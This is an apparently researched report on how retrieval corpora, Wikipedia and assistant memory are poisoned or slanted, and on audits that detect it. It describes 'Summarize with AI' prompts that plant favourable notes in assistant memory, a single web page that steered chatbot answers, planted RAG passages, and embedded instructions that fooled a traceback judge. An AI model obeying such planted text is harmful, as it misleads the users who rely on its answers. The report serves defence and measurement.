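The American Sunlight Project estimates that people in the European Union receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced chatbot answers about Ukraine a month, or roughly one for every 900 residents. It started with surveys of how many people use chatbots for news, then used Google search data to estimate how much of that use concerns Ukraine. It also estimated the number of answers per visit and the share of answers with Russian influence.

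Each step of the estimate adds uncertainty. People may not ask chatbots about the same subjects they search for on Google, and surveys of who uses chatbots don't directly measure visits. The last step may matter most, because using NewsGuard's 33% instead of the 5% from Alyukov and colleagues would make the total more than six times as high. The estimate is a rough indication of scale, and "at least" makes it sound firmer than it is.

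### From a copied post to a Wikipedia source

Mass publishing can also influence AI systems through Wikipedia. VIGINUM found an example in the French edition's article on Operation Prosperity Guardian, a naval operation in the Red Sea. An editor created the article on 22 December 2023, and the next day another account added two Pravda articles as sources. Both articles came from pro-Russian Telegram channels.

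The claims had moved from Telegram to a site that looked like a newspaper, and from there to an encyclopedia. A reader who checked only the reference would see an ordinary news address instead of an anonymous channel. If the encyclopedia passage entered a Wikipedia snapshot, a developer using the snapshot would receive the claims even after blocking the Pravda sites.

EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation, also reports that Wikipedia articles have quoted the network. Riddle, an online publication about Russia, says that VIGINUM documented the systematic insertion of links. The 2024 VIGINUM report describes only the French example, so Riddle's broader claim needs evidence from elsewhere.

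Wikipedia's sourcing rules should exclude these sites, but a volunteer who doesn't recognise the address may assume the reference is good. Once editors know the addresses, they can search the whole encyclopedia for them, so these links are much easier to clean up than Portland's alleged deletions. Editors also have to check the sentence beside each link, because removing the link alone would leave the claim in place and make its origin harder to find.

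### Favourable entries in an assistant's memory

Companies have also tried to influence recommendations more directly. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that websites were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant favourable notes in the memories that AI assistants save about their users. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains the request for a summary that the visitor expects, along with a request to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

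Weeks later, the visitor may not remember clicking the button, and the assistant may treat the note as the visitor's own preference. The most aggressive examples were attempts to save whole passages of marketing copy, with lists of product features.

Microsoft researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct requests of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. Some of the companies worked in health or finance, where a biased recommendation could do real harm, and one sold security products. All were legitimate businesses, not scammers. Free software for making the buttons probably helped the practice spread, since its promoters advertise it as a way to get cited by AI systems.

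These numbers count different attempts, not the people affected. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the notes or whether any recommendation changed. It demonstrated a successful memory entry using a fictional website, but its example of a finance director who chooses the wrong supplier is hypothetical. Results also varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in its own assistant, Copilot. There is good evidence that companies are trying this, but only weak evidence about how well it works.

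An outside auditor would have trouble finding a planted note. Asking the same question from a new account would produce an answer unaffected by the note, and checking public web pages would not reveal it. The affected person could find it in the assistant's saved memories, if the assistant shows them. They could also ask the same question with memory turned off and compare the answers, but this would remove their legitimate preferences too, so a different answer wouldn't prove manipulation.

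### One page about hot dogs

BBC journalist Thomas Germain got much clearer results with a single web page. His 2026 article *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes how he spent 20 minutes getting AI tools to name him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. ChatGPT and Google's AI both repeated the claim to people who asked.

Unlike Microsoft's report, this test shows a changed answer. There was no existing ranking of technology journalists by how many hot dogs they can eat, so the answer almost certainly came from Germain's page. The page only had to be the best match for a question that nobody else had answered, and it needed no odd wording or hidden instruction.

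That makes the question an almost perfect data void, so the result is a poor guide to questions such as which accounting software a small firm should buy. Thousands of reviews and advertisements already cover such questions. A new page might not reach the model, and if it did, other pages would probably contradict it. But many real commercial questions fall between these two cases. A person looking for a specialist clinic in a small town may get an answer that depends on two or three pages, one of them written by the clinic.

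### What could give a campaign away

The Pravda network's methods are not very subtle. VIGINUM linked the sites through their shared designs and neighbouring network addresses, and many articles are copies or poor translations of texts available elsewhere. Developers who remove duplicates from training data could discard much of this material without judging its politics. Rewording each copy with a language model could make that harder.

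The requests behind the summary buttons also leave traces, and Microsoft advises security teams to search links to AI assistants for words such as "remember" and "trusted source". A company could choose other words, but it would still have to ask the assistant to save something, and the assistant could refuse or show the request to the user for approval. The supposed think tank's 73 unsigned reports in two days were conspicuous, but its operator could have published them over a year under invented names.

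A more careful company could avoid leaving traces such as copied text or hidden requests. For example, an accounting software firm could publish ten accurate comparisons with its rivals over two years, under its own name, and always compare the features on which its product does best. Each article would pass a fact-check. Many firms already publish such comparisons as ordinary marketing, usually without thinking of chatbots.

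A search operator could still measure the effect of these articles by leaving them out of the index and comparing the answers. Outsiders can't do that with a commercial index, so they would have to build their own copy of the search results or compare answers from before and after publication, which is less certain.

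## Searching Wikipedia for contradictions and unsupported claims

Anyone can download Wikipedia and check it with software, whereas outsiders can't search a whole commercial index for slanted pages. Some programs compare each statement with the rest of the encyclopedia, and others compare it with the source it cites. Their designers wanted to help editors correct ordinary mistakes, but the programs can also expose some deliberate changes, mostly those that introduce a falsehood.

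### How the contradiction search works

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, describe CLAIRE, a program that takes one statement and looks for anything elsewhere in Wikipedia that contradicts it. For a corpus *C* and a statement *f*, they define the task as

$$\text{CLID}(C,f) = \begin{cases} \text{True} & \text{if some set of documents } E \subseteq C \text{ refutes } f \\ \text{False} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

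An ordinary fact-checking program can stop once it finds a passage that supports the statement. CLAIRE has to keep searching, because even if nine pages support a statement, a tenth may contradict it.

In one of the researchers' examples, the page on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave the age of his colleague Lúcio Costa in 1936 as 29. The system handles such a case in five steps:

1. A language model splits the passage into short statements that each make one claim, such as "Lúcio Costa was 29 years old in 1936".
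2. An AI agent decides what to look up in the rest of Wikipedia. It has ten steps, and each search returns 15 passages. One of them might be from Costa's own page, which gives his birth date as February 1902.
3. If the agent finds several people with similar names, or a term that needs explaining, it can request a short clarification.
4. A model compares the statement with the collected passages and gives it a score between 0 (no conflict) and 1 (a definite conflict). Costa was 34 in 1936, so this statement should score close to 1.
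5. A browser extension highlights the statement for an editor, with an explanation and links to the conflicting passages.

The editor then has to consult outside sources, because a contradiction doesn't show which page is wrong.

Some contradictions appear only when the program combines several pages. The page on Egyptian hieroglyphs dated the first decipherable sentence to the 28th century BC. A second page placed the sentence on a seal from a particular tomb, and a third dated the seal to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century BC.

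### The test set

Semnani and colleagues built their test from a November 2024 snapshot of Wikipedia, using about 50,000 articles that volunteers have marked as especially important. They used a model to extract 89,300 statements and a simpler program to discard those with no sign of a conflict, which left 1,880. People then removed the statements that the model had extracted badly, leaving 955. The researchers and 17 paid annotators, all with graduate degrees, judged that 331 of these contradicted something else in Wikipedia.

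The researchers kept 478 of the statements for the final test. CLAIRE, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, classified 69.3% of them correctly. A simpler program, which searched first and then made a single judgement, classified 69.0% correctly, a difference of one or two statements. Labelling every statement consistent would have scored 59%. On the researchers' main measure, AUROC, CLAIRE scored 75.1%, which means it would give a randomly chosen contradictory statement a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one about three times out of four. All the models in the experiment date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

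The test can't measure how many contradictions the search misses altogether. A statement entered the test set only if the simpler program had already found a possible conflict, so hard-to-find contradictions were unlikely to be included.

Many of the false alarms came from differences that a person would accept. One page valued New York's five-cent subway fare of 1904 at $2 in 2023 money, and another at $1.70. The annotators decided that the difference could be due to rounding. CLAIRE also confused people who shared a name, and sometimes treated two translations of one album title as a conflict.

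### How common contradictions are

To estimate how much of Wikipedia is contradictory, the researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 statements chosen at random from the whole English edition. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of those, so almost half the warnings were wrong. The estimated share is 23/700, or 3.3%, and the usual formula gives its 99% confidence interval:

$$p \pm 2.576\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.033 \pm 0.017$$

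The true share is therefore probably between 1.6% and 5.0%. Semnani and colleagues calculate that this amounts to 37.6 to 121.9 million contradictory facts across the whole encyclopedia, which implies that it contains about 2.4 billion facts in total.

The researchers describe 3.3% as a lower bound because CLAIRE misses some contradictions. But the sample could by chance have a higher share of contradictions than Wikipedia as a whole, so "at least 1.6%" would be a safer claim. When two pages disagree about a date, both statements count as contradictory even if one is right, so 3.3% is not the share of facts that are false.

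The paper also compares rates by subject, which range from 5.6% for mathematics to 17.7% for history. These rates are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 3.3%, and 23 confirmed cases are too few to compare subjects.

Editors have marked very few of these contradictions. *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2025) quotes an earlier project that found contradiction tags on only about 1,200 articles. According to the same project, developers usually strip these tags when they turn Wikipedia into training data. A model may therefore learn from a passage without the editors' warning that it is doubtful.

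### Eight editors and 2.4 billion facts

Semnani and colleagues tested the browser extension with eight experienced Wikipedia editors. Each editor spent 30 minutes on one article with the extension and 30 minutes on another without it, when they could use any other tool, including search engines and chatbots. With the extension, they found an average of 64.7% more contradictions per hour, and seven of the eight felt more confident about identifying them.

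This is promising, but the group was small, and the researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several contradictions. On a typical page the editors would have found fewer, and false alarms would have taken up more of their time. One editor was annoyed by how often the tool was wrong. Another complained that it treated Palladian architecture as incompatible with styles such as Georgian, and so flagged every American building the article listed as influenced by Palladian design.

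A third editor was impressed to see 126 possible contradictions within a few minutes. The paid annotators took an average of 6.5 minutes to judge one statement, with the evidence already laid out for them. At that pace, judging all 126 would take almost 14 hours.

The researchers spent no more than $4,000 on all their experiments, but they don't estimate the cost of checking the whole encyclopedia. If checking each statement cost one cent, checking them all would cost about $24 million. Human labour would be a much bigger obstacle. If CLAIRE flagged the same share of statements as in the random sample, it would produce about 150 million warnings, and people would need about 16 million hours to judge them. Checking a few hundred pages about one company or government would be feasible, but someone would first need a reason to choose those pages.

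### Checking citations

Before CLAIRE, *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues, 2022) introduced SIDE, a program that looks for citations that don't support their sentences. SIDE searches 134 million web pages for alternative sources, and a neural network trained on existing Wikipedia citations scores how well each page supports the sentence. If an alternative scores higher than the current source, SIDE suggests it to the editor.

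The researchers tested SIDE on a mix of citations that editors had tagged as failing and citations from featured articles. At a setting that caught 15% of the failing citations, about 90% of the citations SIDE flagged were failing. This share would be lower in ordinary articles if failing citations were rarer there than in the test. A crude rule based only on the specificity of the web address also did surprisingly well, because many bad citations linked to a general page, such as a newspaper's home page.

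SIDE's suggestions were often useful. Among the 10% of citations that it rated worst, paid annotators preferred its first suggestion to the existing source 70% of the time. In a smaller test on citations that SIDE scored as likely to fail, 43 Wikipedia users chose its suggestion in 26% of cases and the existing source in 16%.

Newer work uses general-purpose language models. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini check about 100,000 cited statements in 1,485 biographies against the sources that a program could open. In the portion they analysed, 26.5% of the statements had no support in those sources. They also compared each article's introduction with the text below it and found no support there for 19.3% of the introductions' statements. The published version (2026) gives slightly higher figures of about 30% and 22%.

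Many of these statements are probably true. An editor may place one citation at the end of a paragraph to cover several sentences, or rely on a book that the program can't open. Whether a source supports a statement is also a matter of judgement. When Walden and colleagues scored 160 statements, they agreed with one another only moderately, and the model agreed with them about as often.

*Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a page on Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's public task tracker, describes another reason for disagreement. A Wikimedia researcher found that a typical sentence made four or five separate claims, and the cited source often supported only some of them. The researcher examined 51 citations that very new editors had added in December 2025. About 30% fully supported the sentence, 25% supported part of it and 25% didn't support it. The rest were in other languages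 or would not open. A volunteer's sample had a much lower rate of unsupported sentences, which the researcher thought was closer to the rate for Wikipedia as a whole.

Access to sources is a serious limit. In the researcher's sample, a program could not evaluate almost half of the new citations because they had no web address, were on sites that block automated visitors, or were behind paywalls. Even so, editors using Wikipedia's visual editor added citations in 78,460 edits that month, so a program that covered half of them would check about one edit a minute. The foundation has been comparing models for this work, including small ones that would be cheap to run. In an early trial on 37 statements, a medium-sized open model judged unsupported statements well but was too strict with supported ones. For example, it faulted a citation because the source didn't mention that the singer Sabrina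 Carpenter is American.

Volunteers have already built their own checkers. One of them reports on a related task page, Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Signal] Identify cases where reference does not support published claim*, that Claude did best in a small test, with a specificity of about 70% and fewer than 15% false positives. Those two figures would add up to 100% under the usual definitions, so at least one must measure something else. The volunteer's tool had only 14 active users. A proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator would let readers request a check on a particular sentence, which would avoid processing the whole encyclopedia.

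Other programs look for missing citations or check existing ones. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026) describes a model that finds statements that need a citation but lack one, and tests it in ten languages. More than 550,000 English Wikipedia articles have at least one "citation needed" tag. *RefVerifier* (2026) checks citations in scientific manuscripts, and its language-model steps take at most 6.3 minutes per paper. In a test on 100 claims, a small model was right 59% of the time when it was given the relevant passages and 54% when the program had to find them. The larger model in the finished tool did better.

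### What gets past both checks

The four kinds of change to the invented Halvery Dam entry show how far these methods reach.

| Change to the entry | Contradiction search | Citation check |
|---|---|---|
| "1,100 of them" becomes "110 of them" | Can find it if another page still gives 1,100 | Can find it if the audit report is open to programs |
| The audit sentence now opens with the 3,100 people who received their money | Passes | Passes |
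| The sentence on fish catches disappears | Has nothing to check | Has nothing to check |
| Three true sentences with good sources praise the dam | Pass | Pass |

The same applies to the edits to the page on AGRA, the farming alliance. The altered target date could conflict with another page or with the cited source. But these programs, like the medical screen that compares answers with a knowledge graph, start from statements that are present, so the deletion of the section on evaluations leaves them nothing to check.

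CLAIRE ignores one-sidedness by design. The instructions to its scoring model include an example in which a statement describes stress as harmful and another passage explains how stress helps people grow. The correct score is 0, because the two take different perspectives but don't contradict each other. This is sensible in a search for errors, since editors would otherwise get a warning about every disputed subject. But it also means CLAIRE won't flag a true paragraph praising the dam, even if other pages describe the harm in detail.

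A citation check could even help an editor who wants to slant a page. Petroni and colleagues assume that the statements in an article are verifiable, and SIDE searches only for sources that support them better. If SIDE found a stronger source for the dam's engineering prize, the favourable sentence about the prize would be harder to remove.

Comparing an article's introduction with its main text might reveal some deletions. If someone deleted the section explaining a dispute over compensation but left a mention of it in the introduction, the program would flag that mention as unsupported. But Walden and colleagues found that about a fifth of the statements in the introductions they checked lacked support, so this warning would hardly stand out. A busy editor might also resolve it by deleting the mention, which would remove the dispute from the article entirely.

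### How honest mistakes hide planted ones

At the average rate, a page with 200 statements would contain six or seven honest contradictions before anyone tampered with it. An editor who worked through every warning could correct a planted false date, but would have little reason to treat it differently from the other contradictions. AGRA's altered date was off by only one year, and honest contradictions are often just as small.

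A planted statement is even harder to pick out by checking citations. At the 26.5% rate in the biographies, a page with 100 cited statements would already have about 26 unsupported ones, and the planted one would make 27. AI-written text may be adding more. Wiki Education runs courses for student editors, and its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes articles that a detector had flagged as AI-written. Only 7% cited sources that didn't exist, but more than two-thirds contained claims that were missing from the real sources they cited. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that far fewer student articles have been flagged since the organisation began warning participants in 2025, but that unsupported claims remain its central concern.

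An auditor could check which side each error favours. If honest errors were equally likely to help or harm an organisation, at least nine out of ten errors would help it only about 1% of the time. This pattern would justify a closer look at the accounts behind the edits. But an auditor who examined 1,000 organisations would expect about 11 such patterns by chance, and sincere admirers could also produce them. Neither CLAIRE nor SIDE records which side an error favours, so a person or another program would have to judge that.

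### When a false claim has spread

Contradiction searches depend on at least one page keeping the correct version. Suppose editors copy the false figure of 110 from the Halvery entry to pages about the river, the operator and the region, while a page on the audit still gives 1,100. CLAIRE could still find the conflict, but the correct page would be the exception. A reviewer who trusted the majority would change its figure to 110, and the contradiction would disappear. A careful attacker could also leave no contradiction to find by changing every page at the start.

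Citation checks can fail in a similar way. If a journalist copies the figure of 110 from Wikipedia, an editor can later cite the newspaper article as a source for it, and the program would find that the source fully supports the sentence. The program would also approve a retracted paper that reported the cited result, and the Pravda articles that an account added to French Wikipedia, if those articles contained the claims they were cited for.

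To avoid this, a program would have to assess whether the source is reliable and independent of Wikipedia. One early attempt was a 2025 bachelor's thesis by Luca-Philipp Grumbach that Bayer lists. It used an article's sources to predict whether the article had reliability problems, but the model didn't work reliably. A list of known bad sources is simpler and would catch the Pravda sites and retracted papers, but not a wrong number copied by an otherwise reliable newspaper.

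## What the cases share, and what each audit can detect

The table sets the main cases side by side. The last row covers honest errors, for comparison.

| Case | Access needed | Kind of change | Was each statement true? | Amount changed | Effect on an AI system | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia edits attributed to Portland | Ordinary accounts | Omission, emphasis, one altered date | Mostly | Pages on several clients, edited by 26 accounts | Not measured | Links between accounts; later, former employees |
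| Edits timed to enter a Wikipedia snapshot | An ordinary account | Any | Researchers planted nothing | About 6.5% of timed edits would be copied | Not measured | A projection from public records |
| Fake articles in medical training data | Publishing text that developers collect | False statements | No | 0.001% of training tokens | Harmful passages rose by 4.8% | Screening answers against a knowledge graph, with many false alarms |
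| Fake abstract in a drug database | Getting one paper into the collection | A false link | No | One abstract in 3.8 million | Drug reached the top ten in 71.3% of pairs | GPT-4 caught about a fifth of the abstracts |
| *Topic-FlipRAG* | Permission to edit stored documents | Added points for one side, plus odd tokens | No obvious falsehoods | Five documents per side of a topic | Stance moved by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 2 | No tested filter was reliable |
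| Wu and Saxena's planted passages | Publishing new text | One-sided selection | Meant to be | One to ten passages per question | Polarization score moved by up to 0.12 | The BiasDef filter, for most questions |
| Pravda network | Owning websites | Copied propaganda | Often not | 3.6 million articles in 2024 | 5% of answers in one audit confirmed false claims, few of them citing the network | Shared designs and network addresses |
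| Contradictions in Wikipedia | None | Honest error | At least one of each pair is wrong | About 3.3% of statements | Not measured | Contradiction search |

All the cases with a well-measured effect are experiments. Researchers who plant their own text know where it is, so they can compare answers with and without it.

Investigators identified the two real campaigns, Portland's alleged edits and the Pravda network, through links between accounts or websites, and considered the slant of the text only afterwards. This may partly reflect the tools they had, since nobody was measuring slant across Wikipedia. The pattern also fits the experiments, in which most filters that examined only the text performed badly.

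The amount of text is a poor guide to the harm. One abstract was often enough to change a drug's rank, while millions of articles had no clear effect on most chatbot answers. Access matters more, because it determines who could carry out the attack. Wu and Saxena's attack needs less access than *Topic-FlipRAG*, so more people could carry it out. They also argue, on theoretical grounds, that it is harder to filter, because passages written without seeing the database overlap with genuine ones in relevance and stance, while carefully optimised passages would stand out.

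### Looking for 1,000 passages among 10 million

The simplest audits, such as perplexity filters, citation checks and the medical graph screen, examine each item alone. Their main difficulty is that poisoned items are rare.

Suppose that a database holds 10 million passages and 1,000 of them are poisoned, a *prevalence* of 0.01%. A detector catches 95% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones, which is a fifth of the false positive rate that Xian and colleagues allowed for their medical detector. The precision, or share of flagged passages that really are poisoned, is

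$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Here π is the prevalence, *s* the share of poisoned passages caught and *f* the false positive rate. The detector flags 950 poisoned passages and 99,990 clean ones, about 101,000 in total, so its precision is 0.94%. A reviewer spending two minutes on each would need about 3,400 hours. For half of the flagged passages to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

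The calculation assumes that laboratory error rates hold in a real database. A 95% detection rate is also very optimistic for subtle bias. If a detector can't recognise slant at all, it flags poisoned passages at the same 1% rate as clean ones and finds about ten of the 1,000.

Reading a random sample avoids the detector but not the rarity. The chance that a sample of *n* passages contains no poisoned one is (1 − π)<sup>*n*</sup>. To make that chance 5%, the auditor needs

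$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\pi)} \approx \frac{3}{\pi}$$

which is about 30,000 passages. Such a sample would contain three poisoned passages on average, and the reader would still have to recognise one. A reader who recognised only half of the poisoned passages would need about 60,000.

Both figures improve greatly if the auditor knows where to look. Suppose the 10 million passages cover 10,000 topics, with 1,000 passages each, and the attacker has put 100 poisoned passages into each of ten topics. Within each of those ten topics, 10% of the passages are poisoned, so a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including a poisoned one. Run on all 1,000 passages in the topic, the same detector would flag 95 poisoned passages and nine clean ones, a precision of 91%. The improvement comes from choosing the right topic, perhaps because of a complaint or a suspicious account.

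### Testing the balance of a whole topic

If every passage looks acceptable alone, an auditor can compare the average stance of all the passages on a topic with a baseline. The number of passages needed to detect a shift is

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta}}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The shift δ is measured in standard deviations of stance. Moving a tenth of the passages by one standard deviation would shift the average by 0.1. α is the accepted risk of a false alarm, and 1 − β is the *power*, the chance of detecting a real shift of size δ. For a test in one direction with a 5% false-alarm risk and 80% power, the *z* values from the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842, so detecting a shift of 0.1 takes about 620 passages. An auditor who doesn't know which side the attacker favours has to test both directions and needs about 785.

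Testing 10,000 topics with a 5% risk of a false alarm for each would flag about 500 clean topics. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the accepted risk by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. The first *z* value then rises to 4.417, and each topic needs about 2,770 passages.

In the example database, each topic has only 1,000. Using all of them, the corrected test would have about a 10% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, so it would find about one of the ten altered topics. Without the correction, it would find about nine, mixed in with the 500 false alarms. Searching the whole database therefore works only for shifts of about 0.17 standard deviations or more. BiasDef looks for slant in a list of perhaps 20 candidates, and a simple test of the average on a list that short could reliably detect only a shift of more than half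 a standard deviation.

The formula also depends on three favourable assumptions. The first is that the baseline is known exactly. If the auditor has to estimate it from a sample of an older version, each version needs about 1,240 passages. The second is that the passages are independent, but ten websites may carry the same article, and those copies should together count roughly once. The third is that the auditor can measure stance without error. Wu and Saxena compared their polarization score with GPT-5.2's ratings of 350 passages and found an average rank correlation of 0.91. If the score tracked true stance that closely, the requirement would rise from 620 to about 750 passages. GPT-5.2's ratings may contain errors too, so the real requirement is probably higher.

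Even a clear result doesn't identify an attack, since legitimate new information also moves the average.

### Accounts and timing

Account analysis looks for people who are secretly cooperating, and it can work without anyone judging the text. The main example is the investigation that exposed the 26 accounts on Wikipedia. Account analysis can find deletions as easily as additions, because an account's history records both.

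One common signal is an overlap in the pages that two accounts edit. Suppose an encyclopedia has 1,000 entries on dams, and 5,000 editors have each edited 20 of them. If they all chose entries at random, two editors would share 0.4 entries on average, but around 300 of the roughly 12.5 million pairs of editors would share five or more. An overlap of eight would almost certainly not occur by chance in any pair.

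Unconnected editors may work on many of the same pages because the pages are popular, like those on famous dams, or because they share interests, as two engineers from the same region might. An investigator should therefore compare a suspicious pair with other active editors of the same pages, and give more weight to overlap on obscure pages than on popular ones. Timing also helps. Shared interests are a less likely explanation when two accounts always take turns editing, or when several arrive within an hour of one another on a page that nobody else has edited for months.

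This kind of audit is weak against someone working patiently from a single account and against a company that publishes under its own name, because there are no hidden links to find. Company databases should be easier to audit than Wikipedia because employees usually log in under their own names, but someone has to keep the logs and review them.

### Old versions and the origin of a text

An auditor with a trusted older copy of a database can ignore the passages that haven't changed since. Suppose 50,000 of the 10 million passages have changed, including all 1,000 poisoned ones, so 2% of the changed passages are poisoned. The detector from the first example would now flag 950 poisoned passages and 490 clean ones, and about two-thirds of its warnings would be right.

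Comparing versions is also the most direct way to find an omission. The deleted sentence on fish catches appears in the old Halvery entry but not in the current one. The auditor can then group the changes by account, publisher and subject, and check whether most of them help the same side.

The method can show only that a new document is new. For an existing document, it needs an older copy, but many websites and company databases overwrite the old text. An operator can cheaply prevent future losses by keeping dated copies, but that doesn't recover text already overwritten.

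For new documents, provenance records let an operator find everything that came from an unreliable publisher and see when five apparently separate passages come from one press release. Repairs may need finer detail. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) traces poison to specific spans of characters, and argues that filtering whole passages often leaves unclear what an operator should remove or repair in the stored text. If one sentence in an entry has been altered, deleting the entire passage would create a new omission.

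### Answers with and without a source

The audits described so far examine the knowledge base. Another kind changes what the model receives and checks whether its answer changes. This measures the effect on the answer, which is what matters to users, and it works whether the suspect text is false or merely one-sided.

*RAGuard* (2026) uses a simple form of this comparison. The system answers once using all the retrieved documents, then again with each document left out in turn, so five documents require six answers. If removing a document changes the answer, that document is worth inspecting.

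Removing one document at a time can miss the bias when several documents make the same case. If three of five documents praise the Halvery Dam in different words, the answer may stay favourable whichever one is removed. Testing every combination of five documents would take 32 answers, and ten documents would take 1,024. It is more practical to remove related material together, such as all the documents from one publisher or all the changes by one account, but this requires reliable records of where the material came from and who changed it.

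An auditor also needs enough questions, because a single changed answer may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues found an average shift of 0.115 with two one-sided documents per topic. If the differences between paired answers had a standard deviation of 0.8, detecting a shift of that size with 80% power would take about 300 questions. These could cover many topics, but the result would then be an average that wouldn't show which topics had changed.

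To audit an omission, the auditor has to restore the deleted text and compare the model's answers with and without it. This requires an old version of the text and control over what the model receives. Outsiders rarely have that control with a commercial chatbot. A changed answer shows that the source has influence, as any useful source should, so somebody still has to decide whether the influence is improper.

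### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Answer comparison can start from a suspicious source, but operators more often start with a complaint. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a tool called RAGForensics for this situation. A user reports a question and the wrong answer to it. The tool then works backwards:

1. It retrieves the five passages that best match the question.
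2. For each passage, a language model judges whether the text pushes towards the reported answer. Its instructions are to ignore whether the answer is true.
3. The tool sets aside the passages that do, and retrieves again from what remains.
4. It stops once it has found five passages that don't push towards the reported answer.

The researchers tested the tool on three attacks and three collections of factual questions, with 50 reported errors for each combination and normally five planted passages per question. It classified between 97.4% and 99.6% of the passages correctly, wrongly flagging at most 2.7% of the clean passages and missing at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones. Its performance stayed stable when they planted up to 40 passages per question. When they disguised the poisoned passages by adding the correct answer, the tool missed at most 4.7% of them.

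These rates are far more useful here than they would be in a search of a whole database. The tool uses the complaint to narrow its search to a small group of passages, about half of which are poisoned, so at a false positive rate of 2.7% it wrongly flags very few clean ones.

RAGForensics did worse in later tests. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes most of the same researchers, tested it on four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. RAGForensics missed between 54% and 87% of the poisoned passages. The researchers attribute this to instructions inside the passages, which misled the language model judging them.

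Their new tool, RAGOrigin, works down the ranking in groups of five passages, checking whether each group reproduces the wrong answer, and stops when enough groups no longer do. It then scores each passage in this range on three measures: how close its embedding is to the question, how well its meaning matches the question, and how much it raises the probability of the wrong answer. A standard clustering method splits the passages into two sets by average score and labels the higher-scoring set as poisoned. In the main tests, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean passages and missed almost none of the poisoned ones. It took about two seconds and cost less than a tenth of a cent per question. Because the method always labels one set as poisoned, an operator must also check that poisoning caused the error. One check, from RAGForensics, is to remove the flagged passages and ask the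 question again. If the same wrong answer returns, the cause is probably the model.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* describes a third tool, TRACE, which does not need a complaint to start an audit. TRACE finds the words in each retrieved document that most influence the model's answer, and raises an alarm if the same words recur across several documents. On three models it detected 95 to 100% of attacks, compared with 85 to 99% for RAGForensics, and it was faster. That comparison used a setting chosen for high detection and reported no false alarms for either tool. At a more balanced setting, TRACE raised an alarm on 13% of clean sets of documents. On 17 clean sets in which at least three documents supported the correct answer, the rate was 39%. Documents often agree because they are correct, and TRACE cannot distinguish this kind of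 agreement from coordination.

All three tools are much better suited to false answers than to slanted ones. A user who receives a favourable summary of the Halvery Dam has no obvious error to report. If someone did report it, RAGForensics would search for passages that push towards a favourable view, and would flag an honest engineering review as easily as a planted one. The tools also trace answers only to text that the system retrieved, so they can't trace a slant to a sentence that someone deleted.

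### Answering from each passage separately

Tracing begins after the harm has occurred. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a defense meant to limit the harm without identifying the poisoned passages. The model answers the question from each passage separately, so a bad passage can't affect how it reads the others. The system then combines the answers.

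In one version, it combines keywords from the separate answers. Suppose nine passages give 2014 as the year the Halvery Dam was completed, and a planted tenth gives 2004. With the settings the researchers used for short answers, the system keeps a keyword only if it appears in at least two of the ten answers. It therefore discards "2004", and the model writes the final answer from "2014" alone. If the attacker had planted two of the ten passages, the system would keep both years.

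The other version combines the model's predictions one token at a time. For each possible next token, the system adds up the probabilities that the model gives it with each passage. No probability can exceed 1, so an attacker who controls *k′* passages can add at most *k′* to any total. If *A* is the highest total from the genuine passages and *B* the second highest, the attacker cannot change the choice when

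$$A - B > \eta + k'$$

The term η is a safety margin the operator sets. For example, if the genuine passages give one token a total of 6.0 and the next 1.5, a single planted passage can raise the second total to at most 2.5.

This reasoning allows a guarantee that holds whatever text the planted passage contains. In the main tests, on two small language models with one corrupted passage among ten, RobustRAG guaranteed a correct answer for 69 to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38% of short-answer questions. Answers to the remaining questions may still be right, but they have no guarantee. In two actual attacks on short-answer questions, the attacker's answer appeared in at most 15% of cases with the defence and 37 to 97% without it. The defence made answers take 1.2 to 3.7 times as long.

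This protection can make longer answers worse. When the models wrote short biographies, Xiang and colleagues required a keyword to appear in up to four of the ten separate answers. The quality of the biographies fell, in one case from 78 to 65 points out of 100. The rule that guards against a single false passage can also exclude accurate information that too few passages repeat. If only three of ten passages about a dam mention the decline in fish catches, the system could discard that fact, and the defence would itself produce an omission.

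### When poisoned passages form the majority

RobustRAG depends on genuine, useful passages outnumbering the poisoned ones. Its guarantee fell to zero when five of the ten passages were corrupt. Fewer corrupt passages can be enough, because some genuine passages don't contain the answer. If only three of the ten do, three planted passages can match them. Xiang and colleagues note that even a person couldn't give a reliable answer from such a set without outside knowledge.

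This condition often fails in published attacks. In *PoisonedRAG* and in Wu and Saxena's main test, planted passages could make up nearly all of the retrieved passages. An honest majority is more plausible when a subject is well covered, as in Yang and colleagues' larger database. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) makes the same criticism of RobustRAG and adds that RobustRAG's extra model calls are too slow for the military networks the paper considers.

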